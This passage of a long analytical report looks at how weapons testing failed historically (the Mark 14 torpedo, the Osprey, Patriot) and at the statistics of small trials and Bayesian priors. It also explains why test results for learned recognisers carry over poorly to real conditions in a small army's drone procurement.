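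Newport could have afforded the net and the drop test on its peacetime budget, since neither required destroying a ship. Finding the magnetic fault would have cost more, because it meant sending torpedoes to other latitudes, but the fleet could have done much of this during its exercises. Admiral William Blandy, the chief of the Bureau, later wrote to Newport that even on peacetime funds much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He also ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device without testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

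In the Bureau's defence, the Mark 14 got better results than British or German torpedoes even before the depth correction, according to the official history. Fleet statistics were also reassuring, with a mid-1943 report listing only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. But the combat reports the Bureau relied on were poor evidence of how the torpedo performed, because skippers often attacked at night and could not see what had happened. Some had also secretly disabled the magnetic exploder and then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes.

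Japan spent far more on its torpedoes. Its navy fired them with live warheads at target ships, and by 1935, after more than a decade of work and several accidental explosions, it had a reliable weapon with a much longer range. A small army could not pay for such a programme, but it could easily afford tests like Lockwood's.

The army with thirty drone flights could repeat the mistake with the depth recorder if it used the drone's own log to determine which vehicles the drone had flown over, because any tank the recogniser missed would also be missing from the log. A cheap satellite-navigation tracker in each vehicle would provide an independent record.

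### The Osprey's missing descents

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. On the night of 8 April 2000, during the aircraft's operational test, an Osprey rolled over as it descended towards an airfield in Arizona and hit the ground. All 19 Marines on board died, most of them passengers helping to test the aircraft as a troop transport.

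The cause was vortex ring state. A rotor that descends quickly with little forward speed can sink into its own disturbed air and lose lift. In a helicopter this usually leads to a hard landing, with the aircraft still upright. On an Osprey one rotor can lose lift before the other, which rolls the aircraft over with little or no warning.

The developers had planned to explore such descents. Their original plan for testing flying qualities had 103 test conditions, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001). Managers cut these to 49 to save money and catch up with the schedule, and pilots flew only 33. The other 16 were at high weight, at airspeeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots. The programme also relied more on simulators, but the flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control. Because the descent tests were incomplete, the flight manual did not warn pilots clearly enough.

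Programme officials rejected GAO's criticism. They told Lewis, a reporter for *Flight International*, that the original plan had covered every contingency and that they had modified it as data came in, as all programmes do. They also pointed out that the pilots had descended far faster than the manual's limit of 800 feet per minute at low speed.

Later flights partly supported the officials. DOT&E's 2003 report *V-22 Osprey* found that the aircraft had a larger safety margin before vortex ring state than other rotorcraft. By then, pilots had mapped the danger zone in extensive descent tests, which closely matched the predictions of computer models. They had also found that tilting the rotors was a powerful way to recover. The programme added a cockpit warning and changed the pilots' training. But the consequences of entering vortex ring state were much worse in an Osprey than in a helicopter.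 DOT&E had known in 2000 that the Osprey could enter this state, but nobody had expected the sudden roll.

The missing flights would probably have revealed the danger, though GAO did not show that any of them matched the fatal descent. They would have cost much more than a fishing net, because testing each condition took flying time in a scarce aircraft with a specialist crew. The programme eventually had to pay for descent tests anyway, after the crash destroyed the aircraft and killed everyone aboard.

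Schedule pressure affected the test pilots too. Lieutenant Colonel Jim Schafer, the operational test director, was flying behind the aircraft that crashed. He told Marine Corps Times (*The long lonely battle to vindicate two dishonored military pioneers*, 2016) that the testers worked for the Navy's test organisation but also felt obliged to deliver a favourable report for the Marine Corps, whose old helicopters were wearing out. The flight was also a training exercise under radio silence. Schafer saw that the aircraft ahead was too high but did not break the silence to stop it.

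The Marine Corps announced that the pilots' drive to complete the mission appeared to be "the fatal factor". In 2016 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work corrected this in a letter to a congressman who had taken up the pilots' case. He wrote that nobody could single out one fatal factor, and that earlier events in the programme had made this accident, or one like it, probable or perhaps inevitable.

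### A clock that nobody left running

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was supposed to protect the area, but it did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

When a Patriot radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next, and the radar searches only that part of the sky. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count into seconds with only 24 binary digits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so the result was off by about a ten-millionth of a second for every tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the error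 had grown to a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels several hundred metres.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours a Scud would be outside the search area altogether. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

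The Army had designed Patriot to shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to move on after a few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those targets. In the terms used for learning systems, Patriot was outside its operational design domain.

Two weeks before the attack, the Israelis had sent the Patriot project office data showing a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Since the shift grew in proportion to the running time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, when Patriot would lose its target. The Army did not do this calculation, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They did correct the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer every few hours would have removed the error, and each restart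 took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Engineers could have run the missing test very cheaply by leaving one battery switched on for a day or two and then checking, without firing a missile, whether it still tracked a simulated target. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war.

American commanders had also chosen not to connect portable data recorders because they feared the recorders could shut the system down. The Israelis used theirs, which is how the error was discovered. The shortage of recordings probably also made it harder to judge how well Patriot had performed against the Scuds it did engage. Its project manager claimed success against 70 per cent of them, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that his documents did not support the claim.

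### A fault that the tests had found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries stopped eight of the nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably the ninth. But the batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one.

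The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the third day of the war when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several causes of the accident. The computer's criteria covered every anti-radiation missile in the world instead of the few that Iraq might have, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have replied to the battery's coded signal, had probably lost power, and the crew had no warning of it. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

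The Army had known about the underlying problem for years. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News in *The Patriot Flawed?* that Patriot crews on the test range would have shot down friendly aircraft if their missiles had been real. The same thing happened in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one, a battery would have destroyed four F-16s. Coyle said hitting the target had taken priority over problems such as friendly fire. Many exercises had shown that the identification equipment performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a lasting fix.

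More range tests might not have helped, because the Army had not acted on the results it already had. But some cheap checks could have reduced the risk. The Army could probably have fed the flight paths of returning aircraft into Patriot's software and counted how many it classified as missiles. The RAF's commander recommended another check, in which a control station would test every aircraft's transponder after take-off.

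The Board also pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the 30 days of the war, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With 60 batteries scanning the sky, even a very unlikely error was going to happen eventually.

The small army's drone has the same problem. Suppose it meets the claim in its assurance case by marking eight in ten target vehicles and wrongly marking one in fifty civilian vehicles. If it flies over ten tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles, it will mark eight tanks and twenty civilian vehicles. Thirty flights over a range with only tanks on it would never show this.

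### A gun that testing stopped

The US Army wanted the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army began production before it had finished operational testing. The gun did badly in tests, and in 1985, after operational trials, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it because it didn't improve enough on existing weapons to justify its cost. The Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion by then. Earlier trials would have saved much of this money, though no unit had to depend on the gun in a war.

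Congress created DOT&E in 1983, partly because of the Sergeant York's embarrassing test failures and the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. In 2025 DOT&E stopped overseeing the operational tests of the Army's new rifle, the first wholly new standard model since the M16 family.

### Drones that missed and boats that collided

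AI-enabled weapons are starting to build a record of their own, mostly in press reports. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Virtus, an attack drone from the German start-up Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark replied that it crashed drones very often and that this was how it developed them. Earlier that year, two drone boats from rival American firms, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, collided in a US Navy test off California after one stalled, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal described another Navy exercise in which more than a dozen boats running Anduril software stopped in the water. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of testing.

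The companies have a point. A buyer learns something useful when a drone misses on a range, and a manufacturer that never reported a failure would be more worrying than one that did. But the buyer still has to see the result and repeat the trial after the repair, before placing a large order.

These reports provide little evidence about learned behaviour. A bad recogniser can make a drone miss, but so can a weak radio link, a gust of wind or an ordinary programming error. Laboratory failures of image recognisers are better evidence.

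### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, including over 100 children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. A target list that nobody had updated for ten years or more could therefore have shown the school as part of the base.

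AI's part in the strike is much less clear. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

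The public therefore does not know whether software proposed the school as a target, repeated an old entry or had nothing to do with the choice. It also does not know which tests Maven had passed. An officer working from an old paper list could have made the same mistake. For these reasons, Minab does not yet belong on a list of failures caused by too little testing of AI.

The pace is still concerning. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every minute and a half, which leaves little time to compare each with a recent picture. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. In peacetime, a military could inexpensively draw a few hundred entries at random from a target list and check them against new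 satellite images. This would test the data that goes into the system, which a test of the model alone would miss.

### A fast programme that worked

Fielding equipment before testing is complete sometimes turns out well. In 2007 roadside bombs were killing many American soldiers in Iraq, often in vehicles with flat floors that took the full force of a blast. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the Mine-Resistant Ambush-Protected vehicle, or MRAP, his top priority. MRAPs ride high off the ground and have V-shaped hulls that deflect explosions to the sides. The Pentagon hired several manufacturers at once and ordered large numbers of vehicles before it had finished testing them. Thousands were in Iraq by the middle of 2008.

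Testers in the MRAP programme ran the most important test early by setting off explosives under sample vehicles, and the Pentagon rejected designs that did poorly. The V-shaped hull was also a proven idea that southern African armies had used for decades. But the Pentagon put off much of the testing for reliability and handling, which led to problems later. Some MRAPs rolled over easily, many needed modifications, and they were too heavy for the rough tracks of Afghanistan, so the Pentagon had to send a lighter version there.

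The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that MRAPs had saved few more lives than cheaper vehicles with medium armour would have, but the Pentagon disputed this. The MRAP still did what its buyers wanted, and more troops would probably have died if the Pentagon had waited another year for complete tests.

Investigators seldom look into weapons that skipped a test and then worked, so such weapons rarely appear in lists of failures. If 80 out of 100 weapons skip an important test, and a tenth fail whether or not they skipped it, eight of the ten failures will have skipped the test even though skipping it made no difference to the failure rate. To find out whether skipping a test did make a difference, one would also need comparable records of the weapons that worked, and nobody has collected them.

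The Mark 14, the Osprey and Patriot therefore cannot show how often too little testing leads to disaster. They are better evidence of how particular faults went undetected. When the Mark 14 was tested against a steel plate in 1943, seven out of ten were duds, and that result would have been just as alarming in 1938.

### What the failures have in common

In most of these cases the testers had replaced a difficult condition with an easier one, which hid the fault. Testers at Newport used lighter torpedo heads than the fleet would fire in war. The Osprey programme used a simulator for some of its flights, and the Army apparently never ran a Patriot battery for as long as its crews did in Saudi Arabia. All testers have to simplify, and a small army has to simplify more than most. But its officers can list every difference they know of between the range and the war, then work out which ones they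 could remove cheaply.

Changes made after testing also caused serious problems. The Navy made its warheads heavier and its torpedoes faster, and the Army gave Patriot a new kind of target. Each change looked like an improvement, so nobody thought of the result as an untested weapon. Suppliers can change a learned model far more often than the Navy changed its torpedoes, and those changes can be much harder to notice.

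In several cases somebody had noticed the fault early. Destroyer crews had seen the mud in 1938, the Israelis had measured the drift in Patriot's tracking, and exercises had shown that Patriot crews would fire on friendly aircraft. The warnings led to no action, or to action that came too late. In its report on the Osprey, GAO blamed incentives across the Pentagon, where a programme that failed a test could lose its funding, so managers had reason to postpone the hard tests and say little about the results. Joseph Cirincione, who investigated Patriot for Congress after the Gulf War, told CBS News, "You don't get promoted for reporting bad news." A bigger test budget would not have changed those incentives. A small army may have an advantage if the officer who runs the test flights can speak directly to the general who decides whether to field the weapon.

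When the torpedoes missed and the Osprey crashed, officials first blamed human error. They were sometimes partly right, since some skippers were poor shots and the Osprey's pilots had exceeded a limit. But blaming the crews also gave the Bureau and the Marine Corps a reason to stop looking for faults in the equipment. A drone operator who accepts a wrong identification from the recogniser will be just as easy to blame, and the army will need recordings of what the recogniser showed him to determine whether he was at fault.

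## How much confidence can a small number of trials buy?

Ten drops onto a steel plate were enough to expose the Mark 14's faulty firing pin. A small test is good at finding faults that show up often, but it gives much weaker evidence that a weapon is reliable. An army can work out how weak that evidence will be on a pocket calculator before testing begins.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the drone finds its target on a fraction R of its flights, and no flight's result affects another's. The chance that two flights both succeed is R × R, and the chance that n flights all succeed is Rⁿ. A drone that succeeds nine times in ten has a 35 per cent chance of ten successes in a row, so ten clean flights prove little. Its chance of 22 in a row is less than 10 per cent, so an army that sees 22 clean flights either has a drone that succeeds more than nine times in ten or has been unusually lucky.

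Statisticians would say that the army has shown a success rate of 90 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. To show a success rate R with confidence C, the chance of a lucky clean run must be no more than 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Take logarithms of both sides, then divide by ln(R). Since ln(R) is negative, the inequality turns round:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Success rate to show | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
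|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by n. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower therefore takes roughly ten times as many trials without a failure.

### What thirty clean flights show

The same formula gives the confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, as 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). For thirty clean flights at 95 per cent confidence, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 per cent. At that rate, 19 of the army's two hundred drones would miss on their first flight. The army would need 74 clean flights to confirm the 4 per cent failure rate promised in the brochure.

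The 95 per cent means that if the drone's true failure rate were 9.5 per cent or more, it would complete thirty clean flights at most one time in twenty. The probability that this drone's failure rate is below 9.5 per cent is a separate quantity, because it also depends on how reliable such drones usually are.

A supplier can make a bound look better by lowering the confidence level. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, reports that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent confidence for components. At that level, thirty flights without a failure give a bound of 2.3 per cent. A bound is therefore nearly worthless unless the supplier states its confidence level.

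Thirty flights look better as a search for faults:

| How often the fault appears | Chance that thirty flights reveal it |
|---|---|
| 1 flight in 5 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 96% |
| 1 in 30 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |

The uncertainty is greater for any particular condition. Suppose the army divides the thirty flights equally among six conditions: open fields, light tree cover and villages, each in sunshine and under cloud. If all thirty succeed, the failure rate in any one condition could still be as high as 45 per cent, because each was tested only five times. A drone that missed 45 per cent of vehicles in cloudy villages and none elsewhere would have an average failure rate of 7.5 per cent, which is below the overall bound of 9.5 per cent. To get that bound in every condition, the army would need 180 flights, thirty in each.

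Pooling the flights is reasonable if the drone performs similarly in all six conditions. A learned model may perform differently across them, so the army should report the 45 per cent figure alongside the 9.5 per cent. A commander whose sector is mostly villages needs the higher figure.

### The price of a miss

A drone with its advertised reliability of 96 per cent has only a 29 per cent chance of completing thirty flights without a failure, so an army that required a perfect score would usually reject it.

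The alternative is to allow for some failures in the plan. With one failure allowed, the army has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

To demonstrate a success rate of at least 90 per cent with 80 per cent confidence, a drone must complete 16 flights with no failures or 29 flights with at most one. The longer test is fairer to the supplier, because a drone with a true success rate of 96 per cent would pass it 68 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the shorter test.

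The army must choose its plan before the first flight. Suppose it starts with the 16-flight plan, sees one miss and then switches to the 29-flight plan. A drone that succeeds only 90 per cent of the time now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from about 19 per cent to 27 per cent. (Sequential tests, which set rules in advance for stopping early, avoid this problem.)

With thirty flights, the bounds at 95 per cent confidence are as follows:

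| Misses in thirty flights | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 19.5% |
| 3 | 23.9% |

The army claimed in its assurance case that the recogniser marks a target vehicle on at least eight passes in ten. Thirty flights can support this claim with two misses, but not with three. Small tests let some bad weapons through, and they also reject many adequate ones. A drone with a 96 per cent success rate would pass this test 88 per cent of the time. One with a 90 per cent rate also satisfies the claim, but would pass only 41 per cent of the time.

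The other half of the claim was that the recogniser wrongly marks fewer than one civilian vehicle in fifty. Showing this takes 149 photographs of civilian vehicles with no wrong marks. With 2,000 photographs, the army could accept up to 29 wrong marks. Photographs are cheap, so the army can set a much stricter standard for wrong marks than for missed tanks, at least for the kinds of scene it can photograph.

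Testers also have to count missed tanks and wrongly marked buses separately. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records showing only whether a classifier was right or wrong can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A score sheet with a column for each kind of error costs nothing extra.

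### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the army parks six tanks and flies over each of them five times within an hour. The light, background and angle hardly change, so the recogniser may well give the same answer on all five passes over a tank. If it always did, the army would in effect have run six trials rather than 30, and the bound would be 39 per cent instead of 9.5. Moving the tanks between flights is tedious, but it may add more information than extra flights would.

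Partial dependence is harder to deal with, because nobody knows how strong it is. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that small departures from independence can significantly affect what an assessor may claim. In an extreme case from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor with weak evidence eventually loses confidence as failure-free runs accumulate, because a very long perfect record can also be a sign that the tests were all much the same. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), however, describes failure-free tests in which an assessor who doubts their independence ends up with nearly the same confidence as one who assumes it.

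The rule also assumes that each condition occurs as often in testing as it will in use. Suppose a drone misses 5 per cent of vehicles in the open and 40 per cent of those under trees. It misses 8.5 per cent on a range where nine vehicles in ten are in the open. The same drone misses 22.5 per cent at a front where half are under trees. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one user to another. They added that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of one environment so as to predict reliability in another.

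An officer could write the expected conditions on cards, with more cards for the common ones, and draw thirty at random. Rare but important conditions may never be drawn. If the army deliberately flies more often in hard conditions, it will find more faults, but it must then estimate how common each condition is in war and weight the results accordingly.

Finally, the rule assumes that the drone stays the same. If it misses on the fifth flight, the supplier may offer a fix and ask to start the count again. Under the plan for 90 per cent success at 80 per cent confidence, restarting would require 16 more flights. This is lenient, because it discards the failure along with the four successes. The more cautious course is to assume that the fix changed nothing, keep all five results and fly 24 more times, for a total of 29. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper gives a software example, based on work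 by Littlewood and Wright, in which 4,602 runs without failure would support a claim, but a single failure raises the total needed to 9,229.

Even this may be too generous, since a repair can make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix could do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. The assumption that a fix changes nothing else is especially doubtful for a retrained recogniser.

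### Why testing cannot rule out rare disasters

Suppose one flight in 10,000 ends with the drone leading its crew to attack their own side. Two hundred drones that each fly once a day make 73,000 flights a year, so the army would have about seven such attacks a year. Thirty test flights would almost certainly include none. The army would need 29,956 flights without such an attack to demonstrate a rate below one in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, about a thousand times as many as its budget allows.

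Richer organisations have the same problem at higher levels of reliability. Aircraft designers often aim for a probability of catastrophic failure of about one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe a single failure in software that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would have to run for an average of more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

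Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the frequent faults tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on six programs. For one of them, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini gave a less extreme example from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

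Systems that rarely receive new inputs but can process them quickly in a test are an exception. If a system handles one input a month and testers can run ten a second, they can cover the equivalent of billions of hours of use in 16 days. Someone still has to judge whether each answer was right, as Butler and Finelli pointed out. The army's planning assistant handles only a few requests a day, but an officer would have to mark each plan, so it could not be tested that quickly.

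Driverless cars are the best-known case. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule and found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least this safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years, at best, to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing reliably that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion.

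Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which is close to the first figure. But they drove those miles in service, and Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before release. Those miles would satisfy the rule only if nobody had died and the cars had stayed the same throughout. Quartz (2026) also mentions that the cars keep to city roads Waymo has already mapped, so the record is weak evidence about icy country lanes.

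Testers can measure the rate of less severe accidents much sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 1.6 million failure-free miles would be enough for crashes of all kinds. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The army can similarly count how often the recogniser marks a bus, which will happen far more often than an attack on one. It then needs separate evidence of how often operators catch the mistake, since they may be less alert after a long night than during a test.

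Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civilian ones because a sophisticated weapon also protects its users from the enemy. A drone that misses one tank in ten can still be worth having. A short test may be enough to estimate that miss rate, but it is a poor basis for claims about rare disasters, such as attacks on friendly troops.

Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. For an armed drone, such a mechanism could be a simple device that stops the warhead from detonating outside a set area. Engineers can check such a device much more thoroughly than a model with millions of parameters. It would not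 protect a bus inside the area, but it would reduce the number of buses at risk.

### What earlier knowledge is worth

The zero-failure rule doesn't account for anything the army knew before the first flight. Suppose there are a thousand drone models on the market. A hundred are good and miss on one flight in a hundred, while the other nine hundred are poor and miss on one in ten. If armies flew each model thirty times, about 74 good models and 38 poor ones would have no misses, so about a third of the models that passed would be poor. If half the models on the market were good, only about 5 per cent of those that passed would be poor.

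Bayesian statistics includes this background in the calculation. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. This gives a direct statement about the drone, such as a 95 per cent probability that it fails on less than one flight in ten. Many officers misread an ordinary confidence level this way.

A prior adds no evidence, however. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure. An observer who starts with a certain kind of ignorance should expect only an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that the system will probably last a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed it before the test. Similarly, after thirty drone flights without failure, the same observer should expect about an even chance that the next thirty will go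 without failure.

The supplier's reputation adds only limited confidence. If its last five products all succeeded, and nothing else is known, a standard formula puts the chance that the next one succeeds at (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86 per cent. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, a strong assumption for a company's first learning system. The army could also base its prior on simulations, or on suitably discounted trials by other armies, but it would have to justify applying either to this drone.

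### How a convenient prior hides ignorance

Assessors can rarely say how probable each possible failure rate is, so they often choose a prior that makes the mathematics easy. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. This implies a 50 per cent chance that the drone misses more than half the time, so the prior is less neutral than it looks. Another is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 per cent.

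A third choice might be to treat the brochure's 96 per cent as though it came from fifty earlier flights with two misses. The following table shows the bounds after thirty clean flights:

| Starting point | Bound on the failure rate at 95% |
|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule, no prior | 9.5% |
| Uniform prior | 9.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.2% |
| Brochure treated as fifty flights | 5.9% |

Every row uses the same flights. With the brochure prior, the bound was already 9.3 per cent before the first flight, so a sales claim had lowered it as much as thirty flights would have. A reader who saw only the final 5.9 per cent could not tell this.

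The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are few trials and no failures, though it usually matters little with thousands of trials. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that a prior chosen for convenience can introduce unjustified assumptions. They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

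Suppose the army's engineers can defend only one statement, that there is a probability q that the drone fails on no more than 2 per cent of flights. The army wants to be 95 per cent sure that it fails on no more than 10 per cent. In the worst case, a good drone only just meets the 2 per cent target and a bad one is only just over 10 per cent, because these are the hardest to tell apart. After n clean flights, the army's confidence is then:

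q × 0.98ⁿ / (q × 0.98ⁿ + (1 − q) × 0.9ⁿ)

| Belief before testing that the drone meets the 2% target | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 35 |
| 10% | 61 |

The zero-failure rule would require 29 flights whatever the army believed beforehand. Zhao and colleagues found that prior belief also changes how many test miles driverless cars need. If testers were 90 per cent sure beforehand that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers. If testers were 10 per cent sure, they would need 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

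A strong prior saves flights only if the drone never misses. One miss raises the total in the first row from 9 flights to 53, even if the engineers can show that no drone of this kind fails less often than once in a thousand flights. Good drones might hardly ever miss, so the cautious assessor treats the miss as strong evidence that this drone is not a good one. In the ordinary calculation, one miss raises the total by less, from 29 flights to 46.

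The method cannot support any claim stronger than the engineers' own target, however many clean flights the army adds, and it can require far more testing than a small army could carry out. In Salako and Muhammad's software example, the uniform prior required 4,602 clean runs. When they kept only a rough outline of that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the number rose to between 39,000 and 47,000. No single prior is the worst case for every purpose, either. A prior that gives a cautious estimate of the drone's failure rate may give an optimistic estimate of its chance of surviving the next fifty flights.

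The method mainly helps a small army by reducing the prior to one number that anyone can question. An officer who writes "90 per cent" on the form has to explain where the figure came from, and a sceptical colleague can check how the result changes if it is 50. An independent evaluator should settle the figure before the first flight, since choosing 90 rather than 10 per cent changes the number of flights needed by 52.

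## Why do test results carry over less well when a system has learned its behaviour?

The calculations for small trials treat each test flight as a sample of future flights, which works only if the tester knows which situations are alike. Testers can usually determine this from the specification for ordinary software, but nobody can determine it in advance for a learned model, so a good result on the test range is weaker evidence of how the model will perform in war.

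### How one input can stand for a thousand

Suppose an artillery program must refuse any target closer than 500 metres to friendly troops. A tester would try one distance well under 500 metres, one well over, and a few at the edge, such as 499, 500 and 501. Every distance under 500 goes through the same lines of code, so a program that refuses at 200 metres will almost certainly refuse at 300 too. Testers call such a group of inputs an equivalence class. Richard and colleagues point out that exhaustive testing of complex systems was never possible, and that testers have always picked a few inputs to represent many.

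AI programs that follow human-written rules, such as older expert systems, can go through the same kind of test. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense describes such programs as "just software".

The drone's recogniser has no line of code for tanks under trees. The army can sort its photographs into open ground, light cover and villages, but the model may group them by other features, such as shadow length or soil texture. It can therefore give different answers for two photographs that any soldier would put in the same category. No document lists the model's groups, so a tester cannot pick a photograph from each one or look for the boundaries between them.

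Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, warn that small and sometimes undetectable changes in input can alter a system's output. They leave open whether anyone can describe this sensitivity well enough to certify a system.

A small change to an image can affect a model's output far more when someone chooses it deliberately than when it is random. Suppose a model multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of either 0.00001 or -0.00001, adds up the results and marks a tank if the total is above a threshold. If sensor noise randomly moves each pixel up or down by one brightness level out of 256, which is too little for anyone looking at the picture to notice, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If someone instead moves each pixel by one level in whichever direction lowers the total, the changes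 add up and the total falls by 10.

Real recognisers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one when the input changes very slightly. Test flights in ordinary noise would almost never reveal the weakness, but an enemy with a copy of the model could calculate it. The enemy can't adjust the pixels in the drone's camera, but painted patterns may have a similar but cruder effect.

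### When the war differs from the pictures

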